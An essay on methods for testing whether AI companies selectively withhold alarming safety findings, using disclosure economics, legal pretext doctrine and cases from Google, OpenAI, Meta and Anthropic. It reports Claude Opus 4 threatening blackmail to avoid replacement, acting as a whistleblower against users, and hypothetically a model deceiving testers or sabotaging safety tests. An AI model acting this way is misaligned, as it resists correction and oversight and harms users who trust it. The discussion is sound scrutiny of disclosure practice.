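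The people who code each finding's risk content, hazard and effect on the company shouldn't know whether the company published it. Suppose the company has ten favourable findings, ten unfavourable ones and ten unclear ones, and publishes exactly half of each group. Coders who know this may decide that the five unclear findings it published were favourable and the five it withheld were unfavourable. The company then seems to have published 10 of 15 favourable findings (67%) and 5 of 15 unfavourable ones (33%), a difference created entirely by the coding.

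To prevent this, someone who won't do any coding can rewrite every finding as a short summary in the same format, with no sign of where it came from. This works less well for findings that coders will recognize from the news, and badly for redacted findings that outsiders know only from a vague phrase. Coders should be free to answer "can't tell" in such cases. The analyst can then check whether the conclusion holds when all the unclear findings are counted one way, and again when they are all counted the other way.

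Fixed rules also leave less room for bias. Many of the antidepressant articles didn't say which outcome was the main one, so Turner and colleagues used the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results section. Coders of AI safety reports could similarly use the first claim about risk in the summary. At least two people should code each finding independently and publish how often they agreed. For the 2022 follow-up, three teams extracted the data separately, then resolved their differences.

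It may help to have different people judge how hazardous a finding is and how it affects the company. A biologist or security researcher can better judge whether it is dangerous, and someone who knows the market can better judge whether it would drive customers away. This separation also makes it less likely that a coder who finds a result embarrassing for the company will assume it was harmless.

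### When alarm is good for business

A finding's effect on the company is the hardest thing to code, because even an alarming finding can advertise the model by making it look powerful. A company that publishes its own model's failures may also seem more responsible than its competitors, which could help it with regulators and cautious customers.

Some critics go further and say that AI companies profit from alarm in general. Kayser-Bril, for example, charges that they flood public debate with future risks. Strauss and colleagues complain that the risks companies disclose are almost all about malicious users, while the companies ignore commercial uses that may do as much harm. If these critics are right, companies publish the alarming findings that make their products look powerful and say little about those that make the products look defective.

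Anthropic's blackmail test is a good case for testing the charge. In May 2025 the company released a 120-page safety report with its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails revealing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the researchers prompted the model to think about long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

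Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reports that Anthropic faced a social media backlash over another result in the same report, in which the model acted as a whistleblower against its users. Some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Before the launch, an Anthropic product manager had told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to encourage a "race to the top" among developers. Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other companies to disclose less. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

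This is evidence against the broad charge, because if alarming findings reliably helped sell models, OpenAI and Google should have been eager to publish some. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious company and may gain more from candour than its rivals. Goldman praised the report as transparent, and the model launched with stricter safeguards than any before it. Angry posts don't show that Anthropic lost customers. A fair coder would probably mark the blackmail result as unfavourable with ordinary users and unclear with investors and regulators.

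A finding from November 2026 fits the charge better. AP (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This would alarm people who fear that AI is advancing too quickly, but might well attract investors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, while Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence, saying it could speed up other developers. That outcome would suit a company that profits from alarm. But the news came amid calls for a slowdown, when a company might not want a reputation for speeding up. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An investor could take that as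 a sign that the models were powerful, and a regulator could take it as a sign that the company had been slow to raise the alarm.

Other alarming findings have no obvious sales value. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. Anthropic disclosed this even though it doesn't make the model look powerful or the company look careful.

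A finding may be alarming because the model is capable, because it behaves badly, or because the company was careless, and it helps to code which. Capability is the most likely to attract buyers and carelessness the least, with bad behaviour somewhere in between. The blackmail result is hard to code partly because it involves both bad behaviour and the skill to work out a threat from a set of emails.

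Coders also have to judge a finding's likely effect on the company from what the company could have known when it decided whether to publish. If they take publication as proof that an alarming finding helped the company, its disclosures count against it as much as its silence, and no record could clear it. Analysts should leave findings that remain unclear out of the main comparison, then report how the result changes when those findings are counted as favourable and when they are counted as unfavourable.

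## First test: are reassuring and alarming findings withheld alike?

Once coders have classified the findings, an outsider can group them by hazard and compare how often the company withheld alarming and reassuring findings within each group. Grouping matters because alarming findings contain dangerous detail more often, so even an honest company withholds more of them overall. If the coders judged hazard correctly, any difference that remains within a group must have a cause other than hazard.

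### Comparing findings of equal hazard

The honest company described earlier withholds 80% of its hazardous findings and 10% of its harmless ones, whether they are alarming or reassuring. A hypothetical biased company has the same 100 findings and follows the same rule, except that it withholds 50% of the harmless findings that are alarming.

| Kind of finding | Withheld by the honest company | Withheld by the biased company |
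|---|---|---|
| Alarming and hazardous | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Reassuring and hazardous | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Alarming and harmless | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Reassuring and harmless | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The two companies treat hazardous findings identically, so an outsider can tell them apart only by their harmless findings. The honest company withholds 10% of both the alarming and the reassuring ones, while the biased company withholds 50% of the alarming ones and 10% of the reassuring ones. A company can't plausibly cite misuse as its reason for withholding a finding that nobody could misuse, so the biased company needs a different explanation for the ten alarming findings it withholds.

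Chance could also produce a gap. The biased company withheld 14 of its 60 harmless findings. If it had picked those 14 at random, the probability that ten or more would be alarming is

p = Σ C(20, k) × C(40, 14 − k) / C(60, 14) ≈ 0.001,

where k runs from 10 to 14 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Statisticians call this a one-sided Fisher exact test. A p of 0.001 doesn't mean that there is a 0.1% chance that the company is honest. It means that luck alone would produce so lopsided a record about once in a thousand times, so some real difference between the two kinds of finding probably affected the decisions.

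Few outsiders will have 60 harmless findings to compare. Suppose they know of only 15, and the company withheld 3 of 5 alarming ones and 1 of 10 reassuring ones. The gap is now wider, at 60% against 10%, but p is about 0.08. If the company turns out to have published one of the three alarming findings, perhaps in an appendix the outsiders missed, p rises to 0.24. A record this small is seldom enough to establish bias, and it can't rule bias out either, because a badly biased company could easily leave the same few cases.

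Outsiders could pool the records of several companies. If five companies each had this record of 3 of 5 against 1 of 10, the combined pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance. That would be evidence about the industry, but outsiders still couldn't say with much confidence which of the five were biased.

### Comparing delays

A company that eventually publishes everything can still favour good news by publishing it sooner, so outsiders should also compare how long the company took to publish similarly hazardous findings, alarming and reassuring.

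Counting how many findings remain unpublished after a fixed time is safer than averaging the delays of published findings, because the average leaves out those still withheld. If a company has ten alarming findings that are harmless to publish, publishes four within a month and still hasn't published the other six a year later, the average delay for the four is under a month, even though 60% of the findings were still unpublished after six months.

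Some delay is reasonable while researchers repeat an experiment. But if reassuring findings come out after three weeks and alarming ones after seven months, and the experiments take equally long to repeat, the need for confirmation doesn't explain the difference.

Delays are easiest to judge when a company has committed itself to a date. Swedroe's *More On The Bad News Delay* summarizes research on firms that changed the date they had announced for their earnings reports. Firms that postponed tended to have worse earnings than expected, and their shares returned −1.77% from shortly after the change until the day after the report. Firms that moved the date earlier were more likely to have better earnings than expected. If an AI company promised its safety reports by a fixed date, outsiders could interpret a change of date similarly, although a late report might only mean that the testers were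 overworked.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What Do Managers Do With Bad News?* (2012), executives report good news quickly but hold bad news until the media are full of bad economic news. An outsider could check whether an AI company tends to publish alarming findings in the same week as a rival's scandal.

### What share prices reveal about bad news

Finance researchers have found a way to detect delay without seeing what managers withheld. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) looked at how share prices react when firms announce news, such as a change in the dividend or in management's earnings forecast.

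Suppose a firm receives three pieces of good news and three pieces of bad news, each worth 2% of its share price. Its managers release each piece of good news as it arrives, and the price rises by 2% each time. They hold the bad news, hoping for something better, then release it all at once, and the price falls by 6%. An investor who sees only the announcements finds that good ones raise the price by 2% on average and bad ones lower it by 6%. Leaks have a similar effect. If investors hear most of the good news before the announcement, the price has already risen and the announcement moves it little.

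Kothari and colleagues found that bad announcements moved prices more than good ones, as predicted, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news relative to good. This is the best-known evidence that companies treat the two kinds of news differently, but it is indirect. *The Effect of News*, a university review of the paper, notes that the difference was smaller after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule against telling selected investors important news before everyone else. This suggests that early leaks of good news also contributed to the pattern.

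Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011) describe another way the pattern could arise. In their model, managers with long-term stakes in a firm disclose extremely good and extremely bad news and withhold everything in between. Investors react more strongly to the bad news even though managers disclose the worst of it.

The threat of lawsuits can make managers disclose bad news sooner. Investors who buy shares while managers are hiding a problem may sue when the price falls, and early disclosure limits how many people buy at the inflated price. Later researchers, who used bets against a firm's shares as a sign that it had bad news, also found that managers tend to withhold it. Managers withheld less when their firms faced a high risk of litigation, and more when they had stronger incentives to support the share price. Outside the United States, researchers have found that managers disclose bad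 news earlier when the market began the year with high expectations for the firm.

Lawsuits may not have the same effect on safety research. Shareholders can sue a company for announcing bad news late, but an injured customer suing the company may use a published study as evidence that it knew of the danger. Lawyers might therefore advise a company to publish bad financial news quickly and safety research slowly, or not to do the research at all.

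A good reputation may also give a company more time to disclose bad news. In work described on The CLS Blue Sky Blog, researchers used machine learning to judge firms' cultures from their communications, and found that investors and lenders were more accepting of late bad news from firms whose culture showed strong integrity. An AI company that the public regards as responsible may likewise face little penalty for a delay.

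Outsiders can't apply the share-price method to companies without publicly traded shares. Anthropic and OpenAI still had none in August 2026, when *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) listed their pre-IPO stock among the attractions for researchers leaving Google. Expert forecasts might be a rough substitute for share prices. If a company's alarming disclosures repeatedly shift independent experts' risk estimates more than its reassuring ones do, the company may be withholding bad news while it accumulates or letting good news out early.

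### Google's reviews of its own research

The record from technology firms shows what evidence this comparison needs and how rarely outsiders have it. In 2020 Google began an extra review of research papers on "sensitive topics". According to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report based on internal messages and interviews, researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing them. These topics included bias in Google's own services, as well as China, the oil industry, religion and self-driving vehicles.

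Reuters described three papers that changed after company reviewers intervened. The first was about the systems that recommend content on services like YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding from real challenges. In the draft, they had raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and political polarization. In the published version, they wrote instead that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness, and they removed every reference to Google products. In the second case, a source said that the authors softened, at the reviewers' request, a passage about Google Translate's mistakes.

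The third paper, about AI systems that reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, is the most revealing. Its authors and the reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. A person familiar with the matter said the draft had explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The authors cut the discussion of legal risks, and Google published the rest. Google therefore disclosed that people might extract private data from AI systems, which is arguably hazardous information, but withheld the possible legal consequences for the company, which are hardly hazardous to reveal. There may be an innocent explanation, since a company could reasonably not want computer scientists to give legal opinions in its name.

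Internal documents show that the review existed and that a manager asked for a positive tone. Four Google staff researchers complained that the company was interfering with crucial research. Google declined to comment on the Reuters story, but Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president, had said that month that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Google and Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, still disagree about how she left. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Dean said the paper ignored efforts to reduce those harms. Reuters couldn't determine whether that paper had gone through the new review.

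All three edits made a paper less alarming or less awkward for Google, and it's hard to see how the deleted passages could have helped anyone do harm. This looks like bias, but Reuters had no count of the reassuring papers that reviewers changed. If reviewers also routinely removed boasts about Google products, the policy would look more like general caution.

The rule that researchers consult lawyers before starting is also a problem for the test, because if a researcher drops a project after that conversation, outsiders have no finding to count. Strauss and colleagues found that by early 2025 company research on bias in AI models had declined, leaving the subject mainly to universities. This could have happened because companies discouraged such work or because they became more interested in other problems.

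The evidence about DeepMind's 2025 publication rules, including the six-month embargo, comes from people's accounts rather than documents. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists at the company. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals to publish, and the complaint about papers unflattering to Gemini came from three former scientists. DeepMind did not deny changing its rules. It said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

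Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the scientists, DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This counts against the simplest charge of bias, because such research would be alarming but probably favourable to Google. If DeepMind withheld bad news about everyone's models, it may have been trying to avoid alarm, controversy or retaliation more than to protect Gemini in particular. It may also have been worried about misuse, since attackers can exploit weaknesses in a popular model.

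The embargo would be a good subject for comparing delays if outsiders knew which papers it covered. It applies only to those that DeepMind considers strategically sensitive. If the company held every paper on a given topic for six months, reassuring and alarming ones would be equally late. Secrecy may also hurt DeepMind's hiring. Nolan reports that DeepMind's share of the researchers and engineers hired across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later, and the analysts who compiled the figures think the publication rules may have made it less attractive to researchers. Rivals' pay offers probably mattered more, but managers who only wanted to avoid a few bad headlines might have found a less damaging way to do it.

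### OpenAI's research on jobs

Research on how AI affects employment, such as estimates of how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs, is useful for this test because almost none of it could help someone commit a crime.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing economic research when the results were negative. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes the evidence. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September and wrote in a farewell message that its economic research team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources said the company preferred to publicize positive results, such as an estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

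OpenAI denied suppressing research and said that it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes because it had put AI into the world. His message could mean that researchers should propose solutions along with problems. It could also become a reason to withhold a problem until somebody has a solution. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the company's chief economist reported to its head of global affairs, whose job includes protecting OpenAI's public image. That reporting line is a reason to expect bias, but not evidence that bias changed any particular paper. Neither account identifies a study that OpenAI refused to publish, so this case adds no withheld findings to the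 comparison.

Four months later, OpenAI published figures that an advocacy arm might have preferred to leave out. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorted more than 900 occupations, covering nearly all US employment, into four groups. About 18% of jobs were at relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% were in occupations where employment might decline but people would still be needed, and only 12% were in occupations that might grow because of AI. The other 46% were likely to see less change.

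These figures are evidence against the claim that OpenAI hides all bad news about jobs, though a company that has just faced that accusation has an extra reason to publish some. It's also debatable whether they are bad news. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) presented the study as a reason to worry less, because workers in the most exposed jobs were using AI for only a fraction of what it could do. Richmond also stressed that the categories were not forecasts of job losses. Someone classifying the findings would mark the 18% as alarming if they compared it with a world without AI, but might mark it as reassuring if they compared it with what a worried public already expected. OpenAI's one apparent disclosure of bad news would then be counted as good news.

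### Facebook's shelved report and Meta's studies of users

In 2021 Facebook, now called Meta, came close to running the ideal comparison by accident. That August it published a report on the posts Americans had viewed most between April and June. They were mostly innocuous, and included a cat GIF and a website for former Green Bay Packers players. Two days later, The New York Times' *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts* revealed that the company had prepared a similar report for January to March but never released it.

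Most of the popular links in the unpublished report were just as bland, but the top one was a news article suggesting that a COVID-19 vaccine might have killed a Florida doctor. Nearly 54 million accounts had viewed it. The 19th most popular page belonged to The Epoch Times, a newspaper known for spreading conspiracy theories. Internal emails showed that executives had debated whether the report would cause a public relations problem before the company shelved it.

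The two reports had the same format and subject and came from consecutive quarters, so one can't have been much more hazardous to publish than the other. The company published the flattering one and withheld the embarrassing one. A single pair of reports is worthless as statistical evidence, since a coin toss would produce the same result half the time. The case is strong because the emails show what the executives were worried about.

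Facebook gave a different reason. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company wanted to make "key fixes to the system" first. But according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021), the company decided to release the old report within about a day of the New York Times story, because of the interest it had attracted. Stone also conceded that Facebook was "guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company". Perhaps the company did make fixes between the two quarters, but it evidently also cared how the report would look.

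A more serious allegation appeared in a court filing that became public in November 2025. US school districts suing Meta said that it had stopped Project Mercury, a 2020 study of users' mental health, after getting unfavourable results. People who had stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta replied that it had ended the study because the study's method was flawed. In a separate case in March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were for young people, but that verdict doesn't settle why the company ended the study.

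Meta's explanation may be true, since people who give up Facebook for a week know they have done so and may expect to feel better. To check this explanation by comparison, outsiders would need to know what Meta did with equally flawed studies that had favourable results, which the plaintiffs had little reason to look for.

### How the comparison can mislead

The comparison depends on judging correctly which findings are hazardous. Outside coders may rate a finding harmless because they don't know enough to see how someone could misuse it. Suppose five of the ten alarming findings that the biased company withheld and the coders rated harmless were in fact dangerous. Moving them to the hazardous group leaves 5 of 15 harmless alarming findings withheld, compared with 4 of 40 reassuring ones, and raises p from 0.001 to about 0.05. The company knows its findings better than the coders do, but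 it also has an interest in calling them dangerous. One solution is to show the disputed findings to a few experts who have no stake in the company and agree to keep them secret.

Alarming and reassuring findings may also differ in quality. A surprising result from a single experiment is often alarming and often wrong, so an honest company may withhold it until someone has repeated the work. Imagine a company that withholds 10% of its solid findings and 70% of its preliminary ones, whether they are alarming or reassuring. If half of its 20 harmless alarming findings are preliminary, it withholds 8 of them, or 40%. If a quarter of its 40 harmless reassuring findings are preliminary, it withholds 10, or 25%. The company looks biased even though it applies the same standard to both kinds of findings.

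Outsiders can reduce this problem by recording how many times researchers ran each experiment and comparing only findings with similar support. They shouldn't rely on the company's own view of which results are solid, because people tend to look harder for flaws in results they dislike. A company may sincerely demand three repetitions of an experiment when its model deceives the testers, but none when the model behaves well. However, matching findings this way splits an already short list into smaller groups.

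A company that expects outsiders to count its disclosures can publish a lot of minor bad news. It might admit that its model is sometimes rude, invents references and gives poor cooking advice, while withholding evidence that the model sabotaged its own safety tests. If it publishes 18 minor alarming findings and withholds the 2 most serious ones, it has withheld 10% of its alarming findings, the same share as the honest company.

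Coders can check whether a company withholds its more serious findings by grading how serious each finding is before they know whether it was published. If a company withheld 2 of 20 findings at random, the chance of withholding the two most serious would be 1 in 190. Even two withheld findings can therefore be strong evidence that the company chose them for their seriousness, provided that outsiders didn't learn about them from leaks, since leaked findings tend to be more serious.

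## Second test: is the stated reason applied consistently?

Comparing withholding rates takes dozens of findings, which outsiders rarely have. A company's stated reason can be easier to check. If a company says it withheld a report because criminals could misuse it, it implies that it would also withhold any other report equally useful to criminals. A single published report of that kind may be enough to raise doubts about the stated reason.

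Four questions help outsiders judge whether the stated reason is the real one:

1. Does the company publish other material that the reason would also cover?
2. Does the company change its reason when someone challenges it?
3. Would a narrower measure, such as a summary or a confidential copy for a regulator, have met the concern?
4. Did the company write down its rule before the case arose?

Judges have long relied on such signs, because employers and officials who act for an improper reason seldom admit it.

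### Similar cases, different treatment

The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, in 1964. Green accused the company of racism, and he and other protesters stalled their cars on the roads to its plant at the start of the morning shift. The next year, the company advertised for mechanics but rejected Green's application because of the protests.

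The U.S. Supreme Court, in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), set out how to examine such a case. Green first had to show that he was qualified, that the company had rejected him and that it had kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to give a legitimate reason for rejecting him. Its reason was legitimate because the law doesn't oblige employers to rehire people who block their gates. But Green was still entitled to a fair chance to prove that this reason was a pretext.

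The Court thought it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious to it. The company could refuse to hire people who had committed illegal acts against it, but only if it applied that rule equally to all races. Hiring statistics could also help, though the Court warned that they might not settle an individual case if the employer had an otherwise good reason. It sent the case back for a new trial, which Green lost.

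Lawyers call the white employees in this argument "comparators." For an AI company that withholds a report on a failed safety test, the best comparator is a report on a passed test that contains an equally useful attack. Outsiders can also compare the withheld report with the company's conference talks, papers about competitors' models and advertising. If a company withholds a biology test because the transcripts explain a laboratory technique, then shows customers how well its model explains the same technique, the stated reason looks weak.

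Comparators rarely match perfectly. Two attacks that look alike to a layperson may differ greatly in hazard, for example because one works on every current model and the other only on a model that its maker has retired. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), a company had accused two white employees and one Black employee of stealing the same shipment of antifreeze, then fired only the white employees. The U.S. Supreme Court held that comparators don't have to be equally guilty for a difference in their treatment to suggest a pretext.

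A company that treats two similar findings differently should usually be able to give a general reason. For example, it might say that it publishes attacks it has fixed and withholds those that still work. Outsiders can check this reason against the company's other decisions. If it has also withheld several attacks that it fixed long ago, the reason doesn't explain its record.

Courts apply similar reasoning to whole laws. A law is underinclusive if it leaves out much of what its stated purpose would cover. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, saying such games made children aggressive. But a psychologist whose research the state relied on had found similar effects from cartoons and pictures of guns, which California hadn't restricted. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law as "wildly underinclusive". The majority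 said this raised serious doubts about whether the state was really pursuing the interest it cited or disfavouring a particular speaker or viewpoint.

A rule that covers only part of a problem can still have been adopted for its stated reason. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that barred candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign money but let their committees ask. The majority reasoned that a state may deal with the most pressing part of a problem first. Similarly, an AI company that restricts biology reports but still publishes equally dangerous cybersecurity reports may simply have started with biology. This excuse gets weaker the longer the gap remains, and it doesn't work at all if the company restricts only the reports that hurt its sales.

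### When the explanation changes

Sanderson Plumbing Products fired Roger Reeves in 1995, when he was 57 and had worked there for 40 years. The company said he had kept poor attendance records. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the Supreme Court reviewed the evidence that this explanation was false. Reeves testified that on the day he was fired, a manager blamed him for not reporting an employee's absence on two days when Reeves himself was in hospital. At trial the company's president said that Reeves had intentionally falsified pay records, but the company offered evidence only that the records were inaccurate. Most of the alleged errors concerned employees whom Reeves had recorded as arriving at 7 a.m. for the 7 a.m. shift. The manager admitted that the time clock sometimes failed and that supervisors then wrote in the time by hand.

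The Court held that if a jury disbelieves an employer's explanation, it may infer discrimination but doesn't have to. An employer knows its own reasons better than anyone, so if it gives a false one, it may well be hiding an unlawful one. It may also be hiding something else, in which case the false explanation is only weak evidence of discrimination. The jury in this case had further evidence, since Reeves testified that the manager had told him he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower.

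If an AI company withholds a finding as dangerous and outsiders show that nobody could misuse it, they have shown that the stated reason is wrong, but not what the company's motive was. The company may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or it may have promised a customer or a government to keep the finding confidential.

Lower US courts often treat a change of explanation as a sign of pretext. A change can be innocent, because a company with several reasons may give only the simplest one at first. It is more suspicious if the company offers a new reason only after outsiders have refuted the old one, or drops its reason as soon as secrecy starts to hurt it. Facebook dropped its reason in this way when it agreed to release its shelved report on popular posts. It had cited the need for fixes, and press coverage couldn't have made them any less necessary.

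The order of events can also show that a stated reason is not the real one. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents disclosed in a lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since he took office, that his staff had looked for another agency to request it, and that he had eventually asked the Attorney General himself. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine justices concluded that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived".

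The justices also noted that the Justice Department had turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of providing the data. If the department had needed the data, it would presumably have wanted to hear about them. The Court accepted that officials often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and said this alone doesn't invalidate a decision. But the only stated reason explained almost nothing about what Ross had done. Without the internal documents, the public would have seen only that one department had asked for a census question and another had agreed to add it.

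### Narrower measures and earlier rules

A narrower measure meets the company's concern while withholding less, so which measures count as narrower depends on the concern. If the company fears misuse, it can publish a test without the wording of the attack, or wait until it has fixed the flaw. If it fears competitors, it can give a regulator a confidential copy. If it isn't sure of a result, it can publish the result as preliminary. A company that refuses every measure that would meet its stated concern probably has another concern.

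But these measures carry risks. Confidential copies can leak, and a summary revealing that an attack exists may encourage people to look for it. So a refusal is good evidence only if the measure would have carried little risk and would have worked.

A company can't easily tailor a rule to a case that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a company announces in January that it will publish every successful attack within 90 days of fixing the flaw. If testers break its model in March and it fixes the flaw in April, outsiders will know in July whether it kept its word. If it had written the rule in May, it could have chosen one that let it withhold the embarrassing March attack.

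But an early rule constrains the company only if it is specific. Anthropic's list of grounds for redacting a risk report is public but open-ended, so the company could add a ground when it needed one. A company can also write a self-serving rule years in advance, for example by deciding never to publish tests of unreleased models. A rule is more useful if it explicitly excludes bad motives, as US rules on state secrets do by forbidding officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment.

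### What redacted contracts hide

Finance researchers have run a large-scale test of a stated reason for secrecy. According to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), US companies must announce an important contract within four days of signing it and file the contract itself either then or with their next regular report. They may redact parts of it, but until April 2019 they first had to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, for confidential treatment. The SEC allowed a redaction only if publishing the passage would help competitors and the passage didn't matter to investors. A company therefore couldn't legitimately redact a passage merely because it contained bad news.

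Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?*, looked for signs that firms do. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022) gives Tesla as an example of why people suspected this. Tesla lost $955 million over two quarters of 2017, and in those quarters it made an unusually high number of redaction requests, which allowed it almost 3,000 redactions.

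Outsiders can't read the redacted passages, so the researchers used short interest to judge whether a company was holding bad news. Short interest measures how many of a company's shares investors have borrowed and sold, hoping to buy them back for less. Short sellers often know much of the same bad news as managers, but they also have other reasons to sell, so the researchers subtracted the short interest they estimated those reasons would produce. When the remainder was high, the company's shares later did worse, its insiders bought less stock, and it was more likely to have published accounts that it later had to revise downwards. The remainder therefore seems to be a reasonable measure of hidden bad news.

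Companies with more hidden bad news made more requests in the following quarter, even after the researchers controlled for the competition each company faced in its products and technology. The link was stronger at companies with lower risk from lawsuits, stronger share-based incentives for their chief executives, and less monitoring by institutional investors. These conditions make it easier or more rewarding for managers to hide bad news, but they have no obvious connection to what a competitor could learn from a contract.

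The researchers also found that when companies made redaction requests while short sellers were unusually active, their profits and share prices tended to do worse afterwards, and their shares were more likely to crash. Companies tended to do better after requests made while short sellers were quiet, as one would expect if they were protecting valuable secrets. Competition therefore seems to have been the real reason for some redactions and a pretext for others.

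This evidence is about averages, so it can't show why a company redacted any particular passage. The measure of bad news is also indirect, and something else might cause both the bad news and the redactions. For example, a company that has just lost its biggest customer has bad news and also has more to lose if competitors learn its prices. The researchers' adjustment for competition may not fully account for this.

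Since April 2019, US companies have been able to redact contracts without asking the SEC first. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) found that companies then redacted more often, and that insider trading around redacted contracts became more pronounced. If the redacted passages hadn't mattered to investors, insiders would have gained nothing by trading on them. Bao, Gong and Su (2025) found that insiders who sold shares after redacted filings made larger profits over the next six months, particularly at companies with private bad news or trade secrets.

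China made a similar change in 2016. *To protect or to hide*, a study of Chinese companies, found that after the change they shifted from protecting commercial secrets towards obscuring bad news. AI companies generally decide for themselves what to redact from their safety reports, so the periods after these changes are probably the better comparison for them. An AI company's readers also have no equivalent of short interest as a warning sign.

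Timing can reveal a motive too. *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?* (Yoo, 2019) found that companies redacted more when wage negotiations with a union were imminent, especially if the union couldn't accurately predict the company's prospects. The parties fix the expiry date of a union contract long in advance, and competitors don't become more dangerous as it approaches. Some of these companies may have been hiding good news, which a union could have used to ask for higher pay. Outsiders could check whether an AI company withholds more in the months before a share sale or a vote on regulation, since neither makes a safety finding more hazardous.

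### The fear of panic

Suppose an AI company estimates that its next model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and withholds the estimate because it might cause panic. Leaders of AI companies have already made comparably alarming statements in public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. If these companies were consistently withholding information to avoid panic, their leaders would hardly have made these statements.

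Fear of lost sales would explain why a company publishes general warnings but withholds an internal estimate, whereas fear of panic would not. The warnings concern the whole industry and mostly its future products, so people who hear them may demand regulation for everyone. The estimate concerns a product that the company is about to sell, and hearing it may lead people to cancel their subscriptions.

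The company could reply that specific news is more frightening. Many people can ignore a probability, but they can't ignore a report that the model in their children's school deceived its testers last week. This is probably true, and it might justify a delay of a few days while the company works out what to tell schools. It wouldn't justify keeping the news from a regulator, because a regulator is unlikely to panic.

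Fear of panic is a stronger reason for withholding bad news when the panic itself does the damage. If a bank admits that it is short of cash, its customers may all try to withdraw their money and ruin it, even if it would otherwise have survived. It's much less clear how a frightened public could make an AI model more dangerous. A company that cites panic should be able to say what it expects people to do and whom that would hurt.

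### What OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how OpenAI had assembled its training data. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change. Critics can't fairly accuse OpenAI of using safety as a pretext here, because it openly gave the commercial reason too.

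When reasons are mixed, outsiders have to ask which one changed the decision. Suppose that by publishing the model's size, OpenAI would gain 5 points in scientific goodwill but lose 6 points in competitive advantage and 2 points in harm to safety, which it sincerely cares about. It would withhold the size, since 8 is more than 5. It would do the same if it had no safety concern, since 6 is still more than 5, but it would publish if it had no competitors. The safety concern is sincere but doesn't affect the decision. If the two losses were 3 points each, neither would be enough alone, so both would affect the decision.

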